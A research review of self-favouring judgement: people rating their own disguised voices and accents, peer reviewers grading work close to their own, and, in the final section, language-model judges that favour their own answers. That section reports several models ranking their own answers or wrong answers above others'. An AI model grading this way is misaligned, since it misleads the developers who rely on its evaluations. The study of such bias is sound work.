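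### Repression, self-esteem or familiarity

Wippler-De Bruin reviews three explanations for the favourable judgements. Wolff's own, drawn from psychoanalysis, was that people repress the recognition of their own product and project their wishes onto it, so that the judgement reveals an unconscious ideal of themselves. Wippler-De Bruin considers this the least satisfactory of the three, because repression is by definition a defence against something painful and it is unclear why it should produce flattery. Wolff had to add a "guiding ideal" that counteracts the pain and lets people judge themselves by what they wish to be.

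Huntley thought that people strive for self-esteem automatically, without being able to report it. Their own product arouses this striving even if they don't know why, so they judge in their own favour. Partial recognition arouses it most, because people then sense a threat to their self-image but don't know enough to be modest.

The third explanation, which Wippler-De Bruin calls behaviouristic, doesn't require such a motive. Judging a series of unknown samples makes people slightly insecure. Their own sample gives them an unnoticed feeling of familiarity, which reduces the insecurity. They then attribute the pleasant feeling to the sample.

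An experiment could distinguish between the familiarity and self-esteem explanations by including samples from each rater's spouse or close friend. Raters should favour those samples too if familiarity is the cause, but mainly their own if self-esteem is. A disguise that prevented even unconscious recognition would remove the effect of self-esteem, but familiarity would still raise the marks as long as the work kept the qualities that make it familiar. Someone else's imitation of the rater's work could receive higher marks for the same reason.

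Under both explanations, people may recognise their own work without being aware of it. Wippler-De Bruin points out that if they do, it is hard to justify calling the work unrecognised. The word is still useful if it means only that raters could not have said whose work it was.

Wippler-De Bruin hoped to turn the phenomenon into a personality test, and predicted that how favourably people judged their own distorted handwriting would depend on how extraverted they were. The study reproduced the phenomenon with a new technique, but found no clear linear relationship with extraversion and only a hint of a curved one. Gregg and colleagues were similarly disappointed by their measures of self-flattery. No known personality test can yet identify the people who grade themselves fairly.

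### The attractiveness of one's own voice

Hughes and Harrison (2013), in *I like my voice better*, used undisguised recordings. They had 80 men and women rate the attractiveness of various voices without telling them that their own were included. According to *Hate the sound of your voice*, a press release from Hughes's college on Newswise, the recordings were of people counting from one to ten, and each rater heard three samples of their own voice.

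The raters gave their own voices higher marks than other people gave those voices, and higher marks than they gave to other people's voices. Each comparison rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. The first compares marks for the same voices, so better voices can't explain the difference, but the raters may have been more generous than the other people. The second compares marks from the same raters, which rules out generosity but not better voices.

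Hughes and Harrison suggest that the cause may be implicit egotism, a tendency to favour things connected with oneself without noticing the connection. For example, people like the letters in their own names more than other people like those letters, usually without knowing why. The result surprised Hughes because many people say they dislike recordings of their own voice.

That dislike has at least one cause unrelated to modesty. A recording sounds different from the voice people hear while they speak. Kimura and Yotsumoto (2018), in *Auditory traits of "own voice"*, suggest that the discomfort may be an example of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a close but imperfect likeness. A nearly right emulation might cause the same unease in the person it copies, which would lower the mark they give it instead of raising it.

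The weak point of the voice experiment is that participants may have recognised their own voices. According to Newswise, the researchers believe that most did not, but counting to ten in an unaltered voice does little to hide who is speaking. In a control task in *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination*, people judged whether unaltered voices were their own. They recognised their own voice 79% of the time, and mistook a familiar voice for their own 17% of the time and an unfamiliar one 13% of the time. They probably did better than unsuspecting raters would, because they were listening for their own voice and had just spent a long session comparing it with others. Still, the 80 raters had three chances to notice, so a fair number may have recognised themselves.

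People may also recognise their own voice without being able to say so. Gur and Sackeim (1979) played people recordings of their own and other voices, asked whose each one was, and measured skin conductance. Some people said their own voice was someone else's, yet their skin responded as it usually did to their own voice. This suggests that asking people whether they recognised themselves is a poor way to rule out a special reaction to their own voice. It doesn't prove that any part of the mind had identified the speaker, since a friend's voice might produce the same response.

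### Women's English in men's voices

The most careful experiment of this kind, reported in *My English sounds better than yours* (Mitterer, Eger and Reinisch, 2020), is about foreign accents. The paper starts with a television commercial that makes fun of a German coastguard who confuses "think" with "sink". Many Germans laugh at the joke but make the same mistake themselves. Mitterer and colleagues suspected that learners hear their own accent as closer to a native speaker's than it is.

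Eger and Reinisch had already found that German learners understand their own English better than other learners' English. When they heard a recording of either "bet" or "bat", they were more likely to pick the intended word if they had spoken it themselves. But people can understand an accent without thinking it correct. Mitterer and colleagues give the example of Daffy Duck, whose lisp people can get used to without taking it for standard pronunciation. Learners could also recognise their own voices in the earlier experiment, so vanity or modesty could have biased any ratings of their own accents.

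Mitterer and colleagues hid the speakers' identities by recruiting only women and making their voices sound male. They recorded 24 German students and former students in Munich reading 60 simple English sentences. They then used software to lower the pitch of each voice to about 59% of its original value and the resonances of the vocal tract to about 82%, with adjustments for each speaker. This preserved the speakers' accents because it didn't change their pronunciation, rhythm or melody.

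The women returned four to eight weeks later. Each heard 240 recordings in random order, consisting of the 60 sentences in her own voice and three others, all four altered. For each recording she answered "how well is the sentence pronounced?" on a scale from 1 (well) to 6 (poorly), similar to German school marks.

Three phonetically trained Germans had already rated all the accents, and a native speaker of British English had checked a sample. Their ratings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. Mitterer and colleagues used the ratings to sort the speakers into six groups of four, each with one speaker from every quarter of the ranking, so that each participant heard a similar range of good and bad accents.

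| Question (lower numbers mean a better or closer match) | Own altered voice | Others' altered voices |
|---|---|---|
| How well is the sentence pronounced? | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| How much does this sound like you? | 2.00 | 3.25 |

The women marked their own pronunciation half a point better than other people's. Among the other voices, moving up one quarter of the experts' ranking improved the mark by 0.46 points on average, so the half-point difference was equivalent to moving up about one quarter of the ranking. An average speaker would therefore place herself above roughly three-quarters of her fellow learners.

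Of the 24 raters, 18 put the three other speakers in the same order as the experts did, and the other six only swapped two adjacent speakers. Evidently, a rater can order other people's work accurately and still place her own too high. The raters also compared their own work with other people's, a comparison that the surveys at NeurIPS and ICML lacked.

### How comparing raters separates bias from quality

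A woman who marks her own accent half a point above everyone else's may be biased, or she may simply speak better English, and her marks alone can't show which. In the Munich experiment, the speaker and the three other members of her group all marked each recording, so her mark can be compared with theirs for the same recording.

A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Speaker A has a better accent than Speaker B, and each woman adds half a point to the score of her own recording.

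| | Mark from A | Mark from B |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of A | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Recording of B | 3.0 | 2.5 |

A marks herself 1.5 points better than B, and most of that gap is deserved. B marks herself half a point worse than A, so she looks modest. The bias shows only in the averages, which are 2.0 for the two marks given to one's own recording and 2.5 for the two given to the other person's. The difference in quality cancels out because each recording counts once in each average. Strictness cancels out too. If B marked everyone 0.4 points worse, both averages would rise by 0.2 and the difference would still be half a point.

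The women in each group all rated one another, so 2.59 is both the average mark they gave other people's voices and the average mark their own voices received from others. The two comparisons that Hughes and Harrison made separately therefore have the same result here, and neither better accents nor more generous raters can explain the half-point difference.

Differences in taste can still explain some of it. As Mitterer and colleagues note, English has no single native accent that all learners aim for. A learner who wants to sound American will pronounce the r in "car" and will probably think better of speakers who do the same. She will then prefer her own recordings without being vain, and arguably without being mistaken. Similarly, a researcher who believes that an argument should start from a formal model will write papers that do so and give higher marks to other papers that do. This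 is a resemblance effect, but it counts as bias only to the extent that the researcher's standard is wrong.

The learner may also miss her own errors because she can't hear them. German speakers make a small difference between the vowels in "bet" and "bat", but they partly use different cues from native speakers. A learner who listens for those cues will hear a clear contrast in her own speech where a native speaker hears a blurred one. This would be a shared blind spot in the sense used for emulations, except that here the speaker and the judge are the same person.

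### Whether the women knew

Only three of the 24 participants said afterwards that they had recognised their own voice. One clearly had, since she rated her own voice as very like her (1.3) and the others as very unlike her (5.4). Another thought that every voice in the similarity test was hers, and the third was between the two. When Mitterer and colleagues left out all three, the advantage for one's own voice was still 0.50 points.

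The answers about similarity are more worrying, because the women gave their own altered voice an average of 2.00, which means they could hear a strong likeness when asked to listen for it. They had also read the same 60 sentences aloud in the same laboratory some weeks before, which might have made them suspect that their recordings were in the set. This wouldn't have told them which voice was theirs, because all four voices spoke the same sentences. But they could still have had the kind of partial recognition that led to the most favourable judgements in Huntley's research.

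One result counts against this explanation. If partial recognition caused the favouritism, the women who found their altered voice most like their own should have given it the best marks, but there was no sign that they did. The test is weak because it depends on differences among only 24 people, who judged the similarity after they had finished marking and may have noticed it only when asked. The experiment therefore makes conscious recognition an unlikely explanation but can't rule out unconscious recognition.

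The sample was also narrow. All the participants were young women with the same native language, mostly from one university, and none had lived in an English-speaking country for more than six months. The effect was large and consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but its size could easily differ for advanced speakers or people who get frequent corrections.

### Other people's voices that resemble one's own

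The original did not produce the emulation's draft, so the closest parallel in the experiment is another woman's voice that happened to sound like the rater's. In the statistical model, each additional point on the similarity scale went with a pronunciation mark about 0.27 points higher.

A rough calculation suggests that perceived likeness could account for much of the favouritism. The women rated their own voices as 1.25 points more like themselves than other people's voices. If each point of likeness adds 0.27 points to the mark, likeness would account for about 0.34 points of the half-point by which they favoured themselves. This assumes that likeness has the same effect when the voice is one's own. The experiment does not directly support this assumption, since marks for one's own voice did not depend on how similar it seemed.

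The cause could also run in the other direction. The women evidently thought their own English was good, so they may have felt that any well-pronounced sentence sounded like them. Mitterer and colleagues partly guarded against this by adjusting for how good each speaker's accent was in general, but that adjustment can't remove an individual listener's opinion of a speaker. A listener who particularly enjoyed a voice could have marked it well and then, in the second task, said it resembled her own. An experimenter could avoid the problem by measuring likeness acoustically, or by using software to make voices more or less like the rater's.

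*One's own and similar voices are more attractive than other voices* (2019) first had people rate the attractiveness of numbers, vowels and words spoken by people of their own sex. A second experiment tested whether the preference for one's own voice extends to variants of that voice and, according to the title, it does. Attractiveness is more a matter of taste than pronunciation is, so this is better evidence that people like what resembles them than that they misjudge its quality.

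People may not be lenient towards others just because they share a broad background. In *Portraying accent stereotyping by second language speakers*, Lan, Xie and Lee (2023) asked advanced learners of English whose first language was Mandarin to rate recordings of other learners and of American speakers. The raters understood some of the learners well but still heard very strong accents in their speech, especially in a passage with a heavy Cantonese accent. Speakers who share only a second language are much less alike than speakers who share habits of pronunciation, and listeners may also apply a stereotype of "bad English" to people like themselves. By analogy, a researcher might be hard on members of their own school of thought but soft on work that follows their personal habits, though how reviewers treat research close to their own is a separate question with its own evidence.

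### Mere exposure and ease of processing

Mitterer and colleagues offer two explanations for the favouritism. One is mere exposure, the finding that people come to like things they encounter repeatedly, even when the encounters bring no benefit. Learners hear their own accent whenever they speak the language, far more often than they hear any other learner's. One theory of mere exposure, close to the third explanation in Wippler-De Bruin's review, is that unfamiliar things cause a slight fear, which fades with familiarity. Mitterer and colleagues find this theory more plausible for language learners than for people looking at invented products on a screen, because every new sentence in a foreign language carries a risk of not being understood.

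The other explanation is that people find their own accent easier to understand and take that ease as a sign of good pronunciation. The participants had all read the same sentences aloud, so knowing the content would have helped them equally with all four voices. Any extra ease must have come from how the sentences sounded.

A voice can be easier to process even when the listener doesn't know who is speaking, as the title of the Association for Psychological Science's *Familiar Voices Are Easier to Understand, Even If We Don't Recognize Them* states. A disguise can therefore hide the source from a rater without removing this ease. A similar idea has been raised about language models used as judges, which may prefer text that is easy for them to predict.

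*Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self‐associated and own voice cues* reports experiments that help separate the effect of a voice's familiarity from the effect of its label. Participants judged whether a voice matched an on-screen label such as "self", "friend" or "stranger". For some of them, the experimenters had assigned a stranger's voice to "self" and the participant's real voice to "friend" or "stranger". When the voice and label did not match, these participants were more accurate with their real voice than with the voice they had learned to call "self". The difference was 0.88 standard deviations when their real voice was assigned to "friend" and 0.68 when it was assigned to "stranger".

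In this task, lifelong familiarity with a voice mattered more than a label learned an hour earlier. But the experiments measured how quickly and accurately people matched voices to labels, and a voice that is easy to identify needn't seem better. Participants presumably also recognised their own voices, so the results aren't evidence about how people judge work they don't recognise as their own.

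Both explanations could apply to an original reading an emulation's draft. If exposure is the main cause, the original's familiar examples and turns of phrase will raise the mark, and each rereading may raise it further, so it would help to record a grade after the first reading. If ease of processing matters more, the original will overrate drafts that skip the steps they would skip themselves. Mitterer and colleagues point out that speakers always know what they meant, so a sentence that nobody else can understand still seems clear to the person who said it. An original can similarly fill a gap in an argument without noticing it. Someone who doesn't know the original's work should therefore judge whether the draft is clear, even if the original judges whether it is right.

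### How far speech can stand in for research

Rating a sentence for pronunciation takes a few seconds and involves no reasoning. A grader of research can check a proof, question an assumption or look up a citation, which might reduce the influence of a vague feeling of familiarity. Logic experiments by Trouche and colleagues provide some evidence for this: more than half of the people who failed to recognise their own arguments rejected them.

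That result need not contradict the accent experiment, in which people favoured their own speech without recognising it, because Trouche and colleagues mainly measured the effect of the label. Detecting an effect of resemblance would also require knowing how other people judged the same arguments. If strangers had rejected 70% of them, the writers, who rejected fewer than 60%, would still have been lenient. People may well become stricter when the label is removed but still be less strict than other people.

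Experts also agree less about the quality of research than about pronunciation. If marks follow a bell curve, two raters whose marks correlate at 0.8, as the accent experts' did, will agree on which of two speakers is better about 80% of the time. The conference reviewers in the study by Bao and colleagues agreed much less often. When experts disagree that much, personal taste can affect the grade more, and the original's taste is likely to favour the emulation.

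The result gives a tentative estimate of *b* in the toy model. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 6 is a tenth of the range, which is 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In the example from the first section, Output A's resemblance to the original's work was 0.7 higher than Output B's. If that difference were worth 0.9 points, *b* would be about 1.3, slightly below the 1.43 at which the worse output wins. The better output would still come first in a fully blind comparison, but by only 0.1 points. Nobody knows whether people prefer their own arguments as strongly as their own vowels, so the calculation shows only that an effect of this size would matter.

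The disguise is harder to apply to research drafts. Software could change the speaker's voice without changing the accent because the two are largely separate properties of a recording. Rewording a draft can remove the writer's pet phrases, but the argument has to stay if anyone is to grade it, and researchers may recognise an argument as typical of them however it is worded.

The comparison of raters transfers much better. Four researchers in the same field could each have an emulation answer the same questions. An editor would put the answers into one plain style, and each researcher would grade all of them, then estimate how likely each was to have come from their own emulation. If the researchers gave their own emulations better marks than their three colleagues did, neither the quality of the answers nor the strictness of the graders could explain the difference. Six groups of four women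 were enough to detect the effect in accents, but each woman marked 240 recordings, and few researchers would grade that many answers. The four would also need to work on similar enough subjects to judge one another's material, so they may share some blind spots, and the comparison would not reveal errors that all four miss.

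## Reviewers judging research close to their own

Scientists often grade other people's work that is close to their own, because journals and funding bodies look for reviewers who know the subject. An original grading an unlabelled draft is in a similar position. The women in the accent study gave better marks to voices that sounded like theirs, and if research works the same way, we would expect reviewers to be lenient towards work that resembles their own. Several studies have found such leniency, but the one with the strongest design found that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own.

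### Reviewers who share a school of thought

In a 1991 study of British committees that awarded physics grants, the sociologists Travis and Collins thought that favours between friends had little effect on the direction of science. They worried more about "cognitive particularism", a preference for work from one's own school of thought. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, quote some of the committees' discussions. In one, a member noticed that all the referees for a proposal came from the same camp, said they "belonged to a mutual admiration society", and asked for more reports. These observations show that members believed in the bias and sometimes tried to correct it, though a member who complains about one camp may belong to a rival one. They don't show how much the bias changed the marks.

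Some reviewers notice the bias in themselves. Teplitskiy and colleagues quote one from a study of humanities and social science funding who was drawn to a proposal about food and worried that excellence is partly "what looks most like you".

Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. They counted the steps between reviewer and author in a network of co-authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer was associated with a score about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). They estimated that co-authors had a 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers.

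Reviewers two steps away in the co-authorship network also gave about 0.09 points more than those further off, although they had little to gain from it, so friendship may not fully explain why co-authors are lenient. *PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, and it accepted about 70% of submissions, so taste and competition should have mattered less than at most journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that people who are close in the network tend to share views on disputed scientific questions, and that this makes them favour each other's work.

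That is plausible, but the reviewers could see the authors' names, and someone two steps away may well know the authors or their reputation. A bigger problem is that authors had nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts, presumably because they expected a kind review, so some of the leniency may come from how the reviewers were chosen. The study also measured how close the people were, not how similar their research was.

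### Better informed and more biased

Closeness can make reviewers more accurate as well as more generous. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate the two effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), sets out the reasoning with a simple model. A reviewer can judge quality more precisely in their own area, but also gets a personal benefit, *B*, when a project in that area wins funding. The committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. The reviewer therefore follows this rule:

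recommend the project if its expected quality > *U* − *B*

For projects in other areas, *B* is zero. If *U* is 7 and *B* is 1, the reviewer recommends everything in their own area that they expect to be worth more than 6. The committee knows this, but should still take the advice as long as the recommended projects are worth more than 7 on average. If *B* is too large, the advice becomes useless and the committee ignores it.

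The model may also help distinguish expertise from bias. An expert reviewer raises the chance of funding for strong applications and lowers it for weak ones, while a biased reviewer raises it for both. On a graph of the chance of funding against quality, expertise makes the line steeper and bias shifts the whole line up. In the terms used for emulations, expertise improves ordering accuracy and bias adds level error.

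Li tested this on nearly 100,000 grant applications, counting an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because widely cited applicants are probably better, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones. According to the online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, applicants matched this way were of similar quality.

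Li estimated the quality of rejected applications by counting citations to papers that the applicant published on the same subject soon afterwards, too early for a grant to have paid for them. Such papers exist because applicants often ask for money for work they have nearly finished.

Each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 2.2%, according to Teplitskiy and colleagues. If that increase is relative, it is small, turning a 20% chance into about 20.4%. Committees were also better at identifying the strongest applications in areas close to their members' own. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

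In the published article, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so the balance could easily be different elsewhere. The benefit may also come partly from measuring quality by citations. A reviewer who cites an applicant belongs to the community that will cite the applicant's next paper, and may be good at predicting what that community will like. Reviewers also knew who the applicants were, so Li's measure of bias includes any loyalty to the person as well as to the kind of work.

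### Papers that cite the reviewer

In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether reviewers gave higher scores to papers that cited them. They studied ICML 2020 and EC 2021, a smaller conference on economics and computation, both of which hid authors' names from reviewers. To allow for differences in quality, they compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave the same paper. The analysis covered 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers.

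At EC, reviewers whose work a paper cited scored it 0.23 points higher than uncited reviewers did, on a five-point scale. At ICML, the difference was 0.16 points on a six-point scale in the main statistical model. It was 0.42 in a stricter comparison that matched cited and uncited reviewers on expertise, seniority and interest in the paper, but only 60 papers qualified, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.73. An extra point from one reviewer improved a paper's position in the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 points would improve it by about 2.5%.

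Uncited reviewers may rightly mark a paper down for ignoring their relevant work, which other reviewers might not know about, and this could explain part of the effect. But Stelmakh and colleagues examined the 110 EC reviews that complained of missing references, found only three valid complaints about the reviewer's own work, and excluded those papers. However, the conferences did not assign reviewers at random, so cited reviewers may have been more lenient for reasons other than being cited.

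This is also weaker evidence about resemblance than it seems. To isolate the effect of the citation, Stelmakh and colleagues controlled for reviewers' expertise and, at ICML, for how much a paper's text overlapped with the reviewer's own publications, which removes some of the effect of resemblance. The remaining effect may come mostly from gratitude or self-interest, since citations help a researcher's career.

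An emulation trained on a researcher's papers will probably cite them often. Those citations could raise the mark that researcher gives the draft and reveal where it came from. Before a blind grading, an editor could replace every reference in every text with a neutral description of the result it supports. The grader couldn't then check the references, so someone else would have to.

### Harsher marks from closer experts

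For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with an American medical school to run a competition for ideas about hormone-related diseases. It attracted 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The 142 evaluators were researchers at the school, some of whom had never published on these diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

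A trained librarian gave every proposal keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's publications, using a measure called cosine similarity:

closeness = (*p* · *e*) ÷ (|*p*| × |*e*|)

Here *p* lists which keywords apply to the proposal, and *e* lists how many of the evaluator's papers carry each keyword. The result is 0 if the lists share no keywords and 1 if they have the same keywords in the same proportions. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked all 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

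Evaluators gave the lowest scores to the proposals closest to their own research. The most distant proposals scored 0.86 points higher than the closest, after adjusting for the quality of each proposal and the strictness of each evaluator. The standard error was 0.33, so the true difference is probably between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Scores varied a lot overall, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

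Boudreau and colleagues think that experts whose work is closer to a proposal see more of its flaws. Anyone can understand that a cure for diabetes would be valuable, but it takes a specialist to see that the proposed experiment won't work. Distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than those of closer experts, which suggests that the distant evaluators weren't merely guessing.

Rivalry could also make experts harsh. If so, evaluators might be especially hard on the proposals closest to their own work, or on those that were both close and novel. Boudreau and colleagues found neither pattern, and the effect did not differ clearly with the evaluator's seniority or gender. This makes rivalry less likely as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because mild rivalry could increase gradually with closeness, just as knowledge does.

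The experiment can't show whether the harsh scores were more accurate, because nobody knows how good the proposals were. It does show that evaluators' closeness to the research affects how proposals rank as well as how high they score. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluators, the average proposal moved by about 32 places. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the movement must be noise, though, since a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable.

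Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments in working peer-review systems and concludes that the choice of reviewer affects judgements more than checklists and similar aids do. The review assesses the 2016 experiment, which Boudreau helped design, but some newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2025 trial at three *BMJ* journals, Rethlefsen and colleagues randomly assigned an extra reviewer, a librarian who specialised in literature searches, to half of 400 manuscripts that reviewed existing research. The journals were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject these manuscripts at the first decision than the others. This fits the idea that specialists find more flaws, but any additional reviewer might have had a similar effect.

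### Why the results differ

The four studies that measured an effect differ in what they counted as close:

| Study | Sign of closeness | Authors' names hidden | Random assignment | Closer reviewers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | No | No | More generous |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Links between co-authors | No | No | More generous |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | Paper cited the reviewer | Yes | No | More generous |
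| Boudreau and colleagues | Shared subject keywords | Yes | Yes | Harsher |

The last row is the only one that rules out both favours to known authors and a biased choice of reviewers, but it isn't enough on its own, because shared keywords mostly show that two people study the same things. Researchers who have argued for years about the cause of a disease may have nearly identical keywords, so an evaluator may have been harsh on a close proposal because it took the other side.

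Closeness can affect a mark in at least four ways. Reviewers may give a lower mark because they know the subject's pitfalls or see the researchers as rivals. Loyalty to an approach can also raise the mark, as can the prospect of more money for the reviewer's field or more citations for their papers. These influences can all operate at once, so the studies may disagree because they capture different mixtures of them.

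Knowledge and loyalty can both affect the same review. Suppose a neuroscientist who works with mice reviews a study that used the wrong strain of mouse. They will notice the mistake, but they are unlikely to object that mice tell us little about people. A reviewer who studies human patients may make that objection and miss the problem with the strain. The mouse researcher would be harsher than the other reviewer if the study's main weakness was the strain, and more lenient if it was the use of mice.

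Boudreau and colleagues suggest that hidden names and the absence of committee discussion may explain why their result differs from Li's. Hidden names can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers Stelmakh and colleagues studied couldn't see names either, although they had a personal reason to like being cited. The tasks also differed, and someone judging an idea's likely impact has more room to imagine problems than someone checking a finished paper.

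An experiment could separate the effects of knowledge and loyalty by asking reviewers beforehand where they stand on their field's main disputes, then randomly assigning them anonymous proposals from both sides. If knowledge makes reviewers harsh, specialists should be stricter than outsiders with both sides. If loyalty matters, specialists should also be kinder to their own side than to the other.

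### What this means for an original

The direction of the resemblance effect in research is therefore uncertain. In the first section's toy model, the accent study implied that *b* is about 1.3. If shared keywords count as resemblance, the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues implies that it is about −0.9. An original with the negative value would underrate the drafts most like their own work. They would wrongly prefer Output B whenever Output A was better by less than about 0.6 points, given the earlier resemblance scores of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B.

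Even a negative *b* might not be a bias, because a grader who gives a low mark for a real flaw is grading well.

An emulation resembles its original in both subject and approach, and which similarity affects the original's judgment more may change as the emulation improves. The original will quickly notice a crude emulation's mistakes about their subject. A faithful emulation will make fewer such mistakes and argue from assumptions the original accepts. The original might therefore be too harsh on early versions and too lenient on later ones, which would make progress look faster than it was. No one seems to have tested this.

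Replacing the original with a more distant grader would reduce any loyalty to the approach, but it would also lose expertise. Which matters more depends on the drafts being compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original adds one point to any draft that resembles their work, and that their marks for such drafts also have a random error with a standard deviation of one point. An outsider adds no points, but their error has a standard deviation of two points, as does the original's on unfamiliar work. Suppose also that the true quality of one draft is 7 and that of the other is 6.

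| Comparison | Original picks the better one | Outsider picks the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the emulation's drafts | 76% | 64% |
| A draft worth 6 and an unfamiliar paper worth 7 | 50% | 64% |

When the emulation produced both items, the extra point goes to both and cancels out, as it may when researchers rank their own conference papers. The original's expertise then makes them the better judge. If the emulation produced only one of the items, the extra point hides the real difference between them, and the original does no better than chance. The 76% figure assumes that both drafts resemble the original's work equally and that the original can see the errors that distinguish them.

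A researcher on the same subject who disagrees with the original's approach might be a better substitute than an outsider. They would know most of the same pitfalls without sharing all the same assumptions. They might be unfair to the emulation too, so it would help if they and the original both graded the same unlabelled texts, including some by people on each side, and gave reasons for their marks. Where they disagree, a third expert could check whether the critic has found a real error or only an unfamiliar way of working.

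## Language models judging text like their own

A team worried about an original's biases might have a language model grade the emulation's drafts instead. Developers already use models to judge other models' answers, but these judges often favour answers they wrote themselves. This bias is useful to study because researchers can separately measure or change a label, recognition of authorship and familiarity in a model, while the three are hard to separate in people. The results aren't evidence about people, because a model has no career to protect and similar marks can have quite different causes.

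Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from other sources. Suppose a model and a rival each summarise 100 articles equally well. An unbiased judge should choose the model's summary about 50 times, so if the model chooses its own 60 times, that suggests self-preference.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it, then for a text of *n* words:

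perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose that after "The results were" a model gives "statistically" a probability of 1/5, and then gives "significant" 4/5. The perplexity of those two words is 2.5. If it instead gives "quietly" 1/100 and then "devastating" 1/4, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Models write by picking words they give a high probability, so a model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model.

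### Two explanations from 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. "Recognise" here means only that a model can pick out its own text, not that it has any idea of itself. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of two other models and human writers 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also trained two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to recognise their own summaries, and found that the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries.

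Training a model to pick its own text when asked one question might teach it to pick that text when asked any question. Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels that showed who had written each summary. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label. On the other set, and for Llama 2, the swap made no clear difference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attributed this bias to familiarity. The models they tested gave low-perplexity text higher marks than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, a model favours its own text only because that text is predictable to it.

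If a model prefers its own text because it recognises it, the preference should disappear when it fails to recognise the text. If it prefers the text because it is familiar, the preference should disappear when the competing texts are equally unsurprising to the model, and the model should also favour a good imitation of its writing.

### Whether the preference is deserved

A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two models from 2024. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama chose Qwen's in 50.0%. A panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers, even though it favored them slightly more than Llama did. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed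 with human judges on only 74 of 100 comparisons in a separate check.

Another approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge, as Mitterer and colleagues did with accents. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias was:

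bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, with a bias of +0.97, but much of that high ranking was deserved, because the other judges also ranked it first overall. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of their competitors, but still 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

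This comparison can't show which judge was right. A model's score for its own answer might reflect real merits that the other seven models' scores don't. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published their results.

Judges may also choose their own wrong answers simply because they can't tell that they are wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore looked at questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They compared how often the judge chose that answer over a better one with how often it chose another model's bad answer over the same better one:

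surplus = chance of choosing its own bad answer − chance of choosing another model's bad answer

On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own 32.9% of the time, 4.7 points less often than it chose other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after correcting for how often models chose other models' wrong answers.

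When Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. This casts doubt on the 2024 evidence that these models favour their own summaries, although the researchers relied on GPT-5 to identify the inferior ones. The models with the largest surpluses tended to be bigger, which may help explain why all eight of the newer models in the medical study showed some bias.

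### Recognition against familiarity

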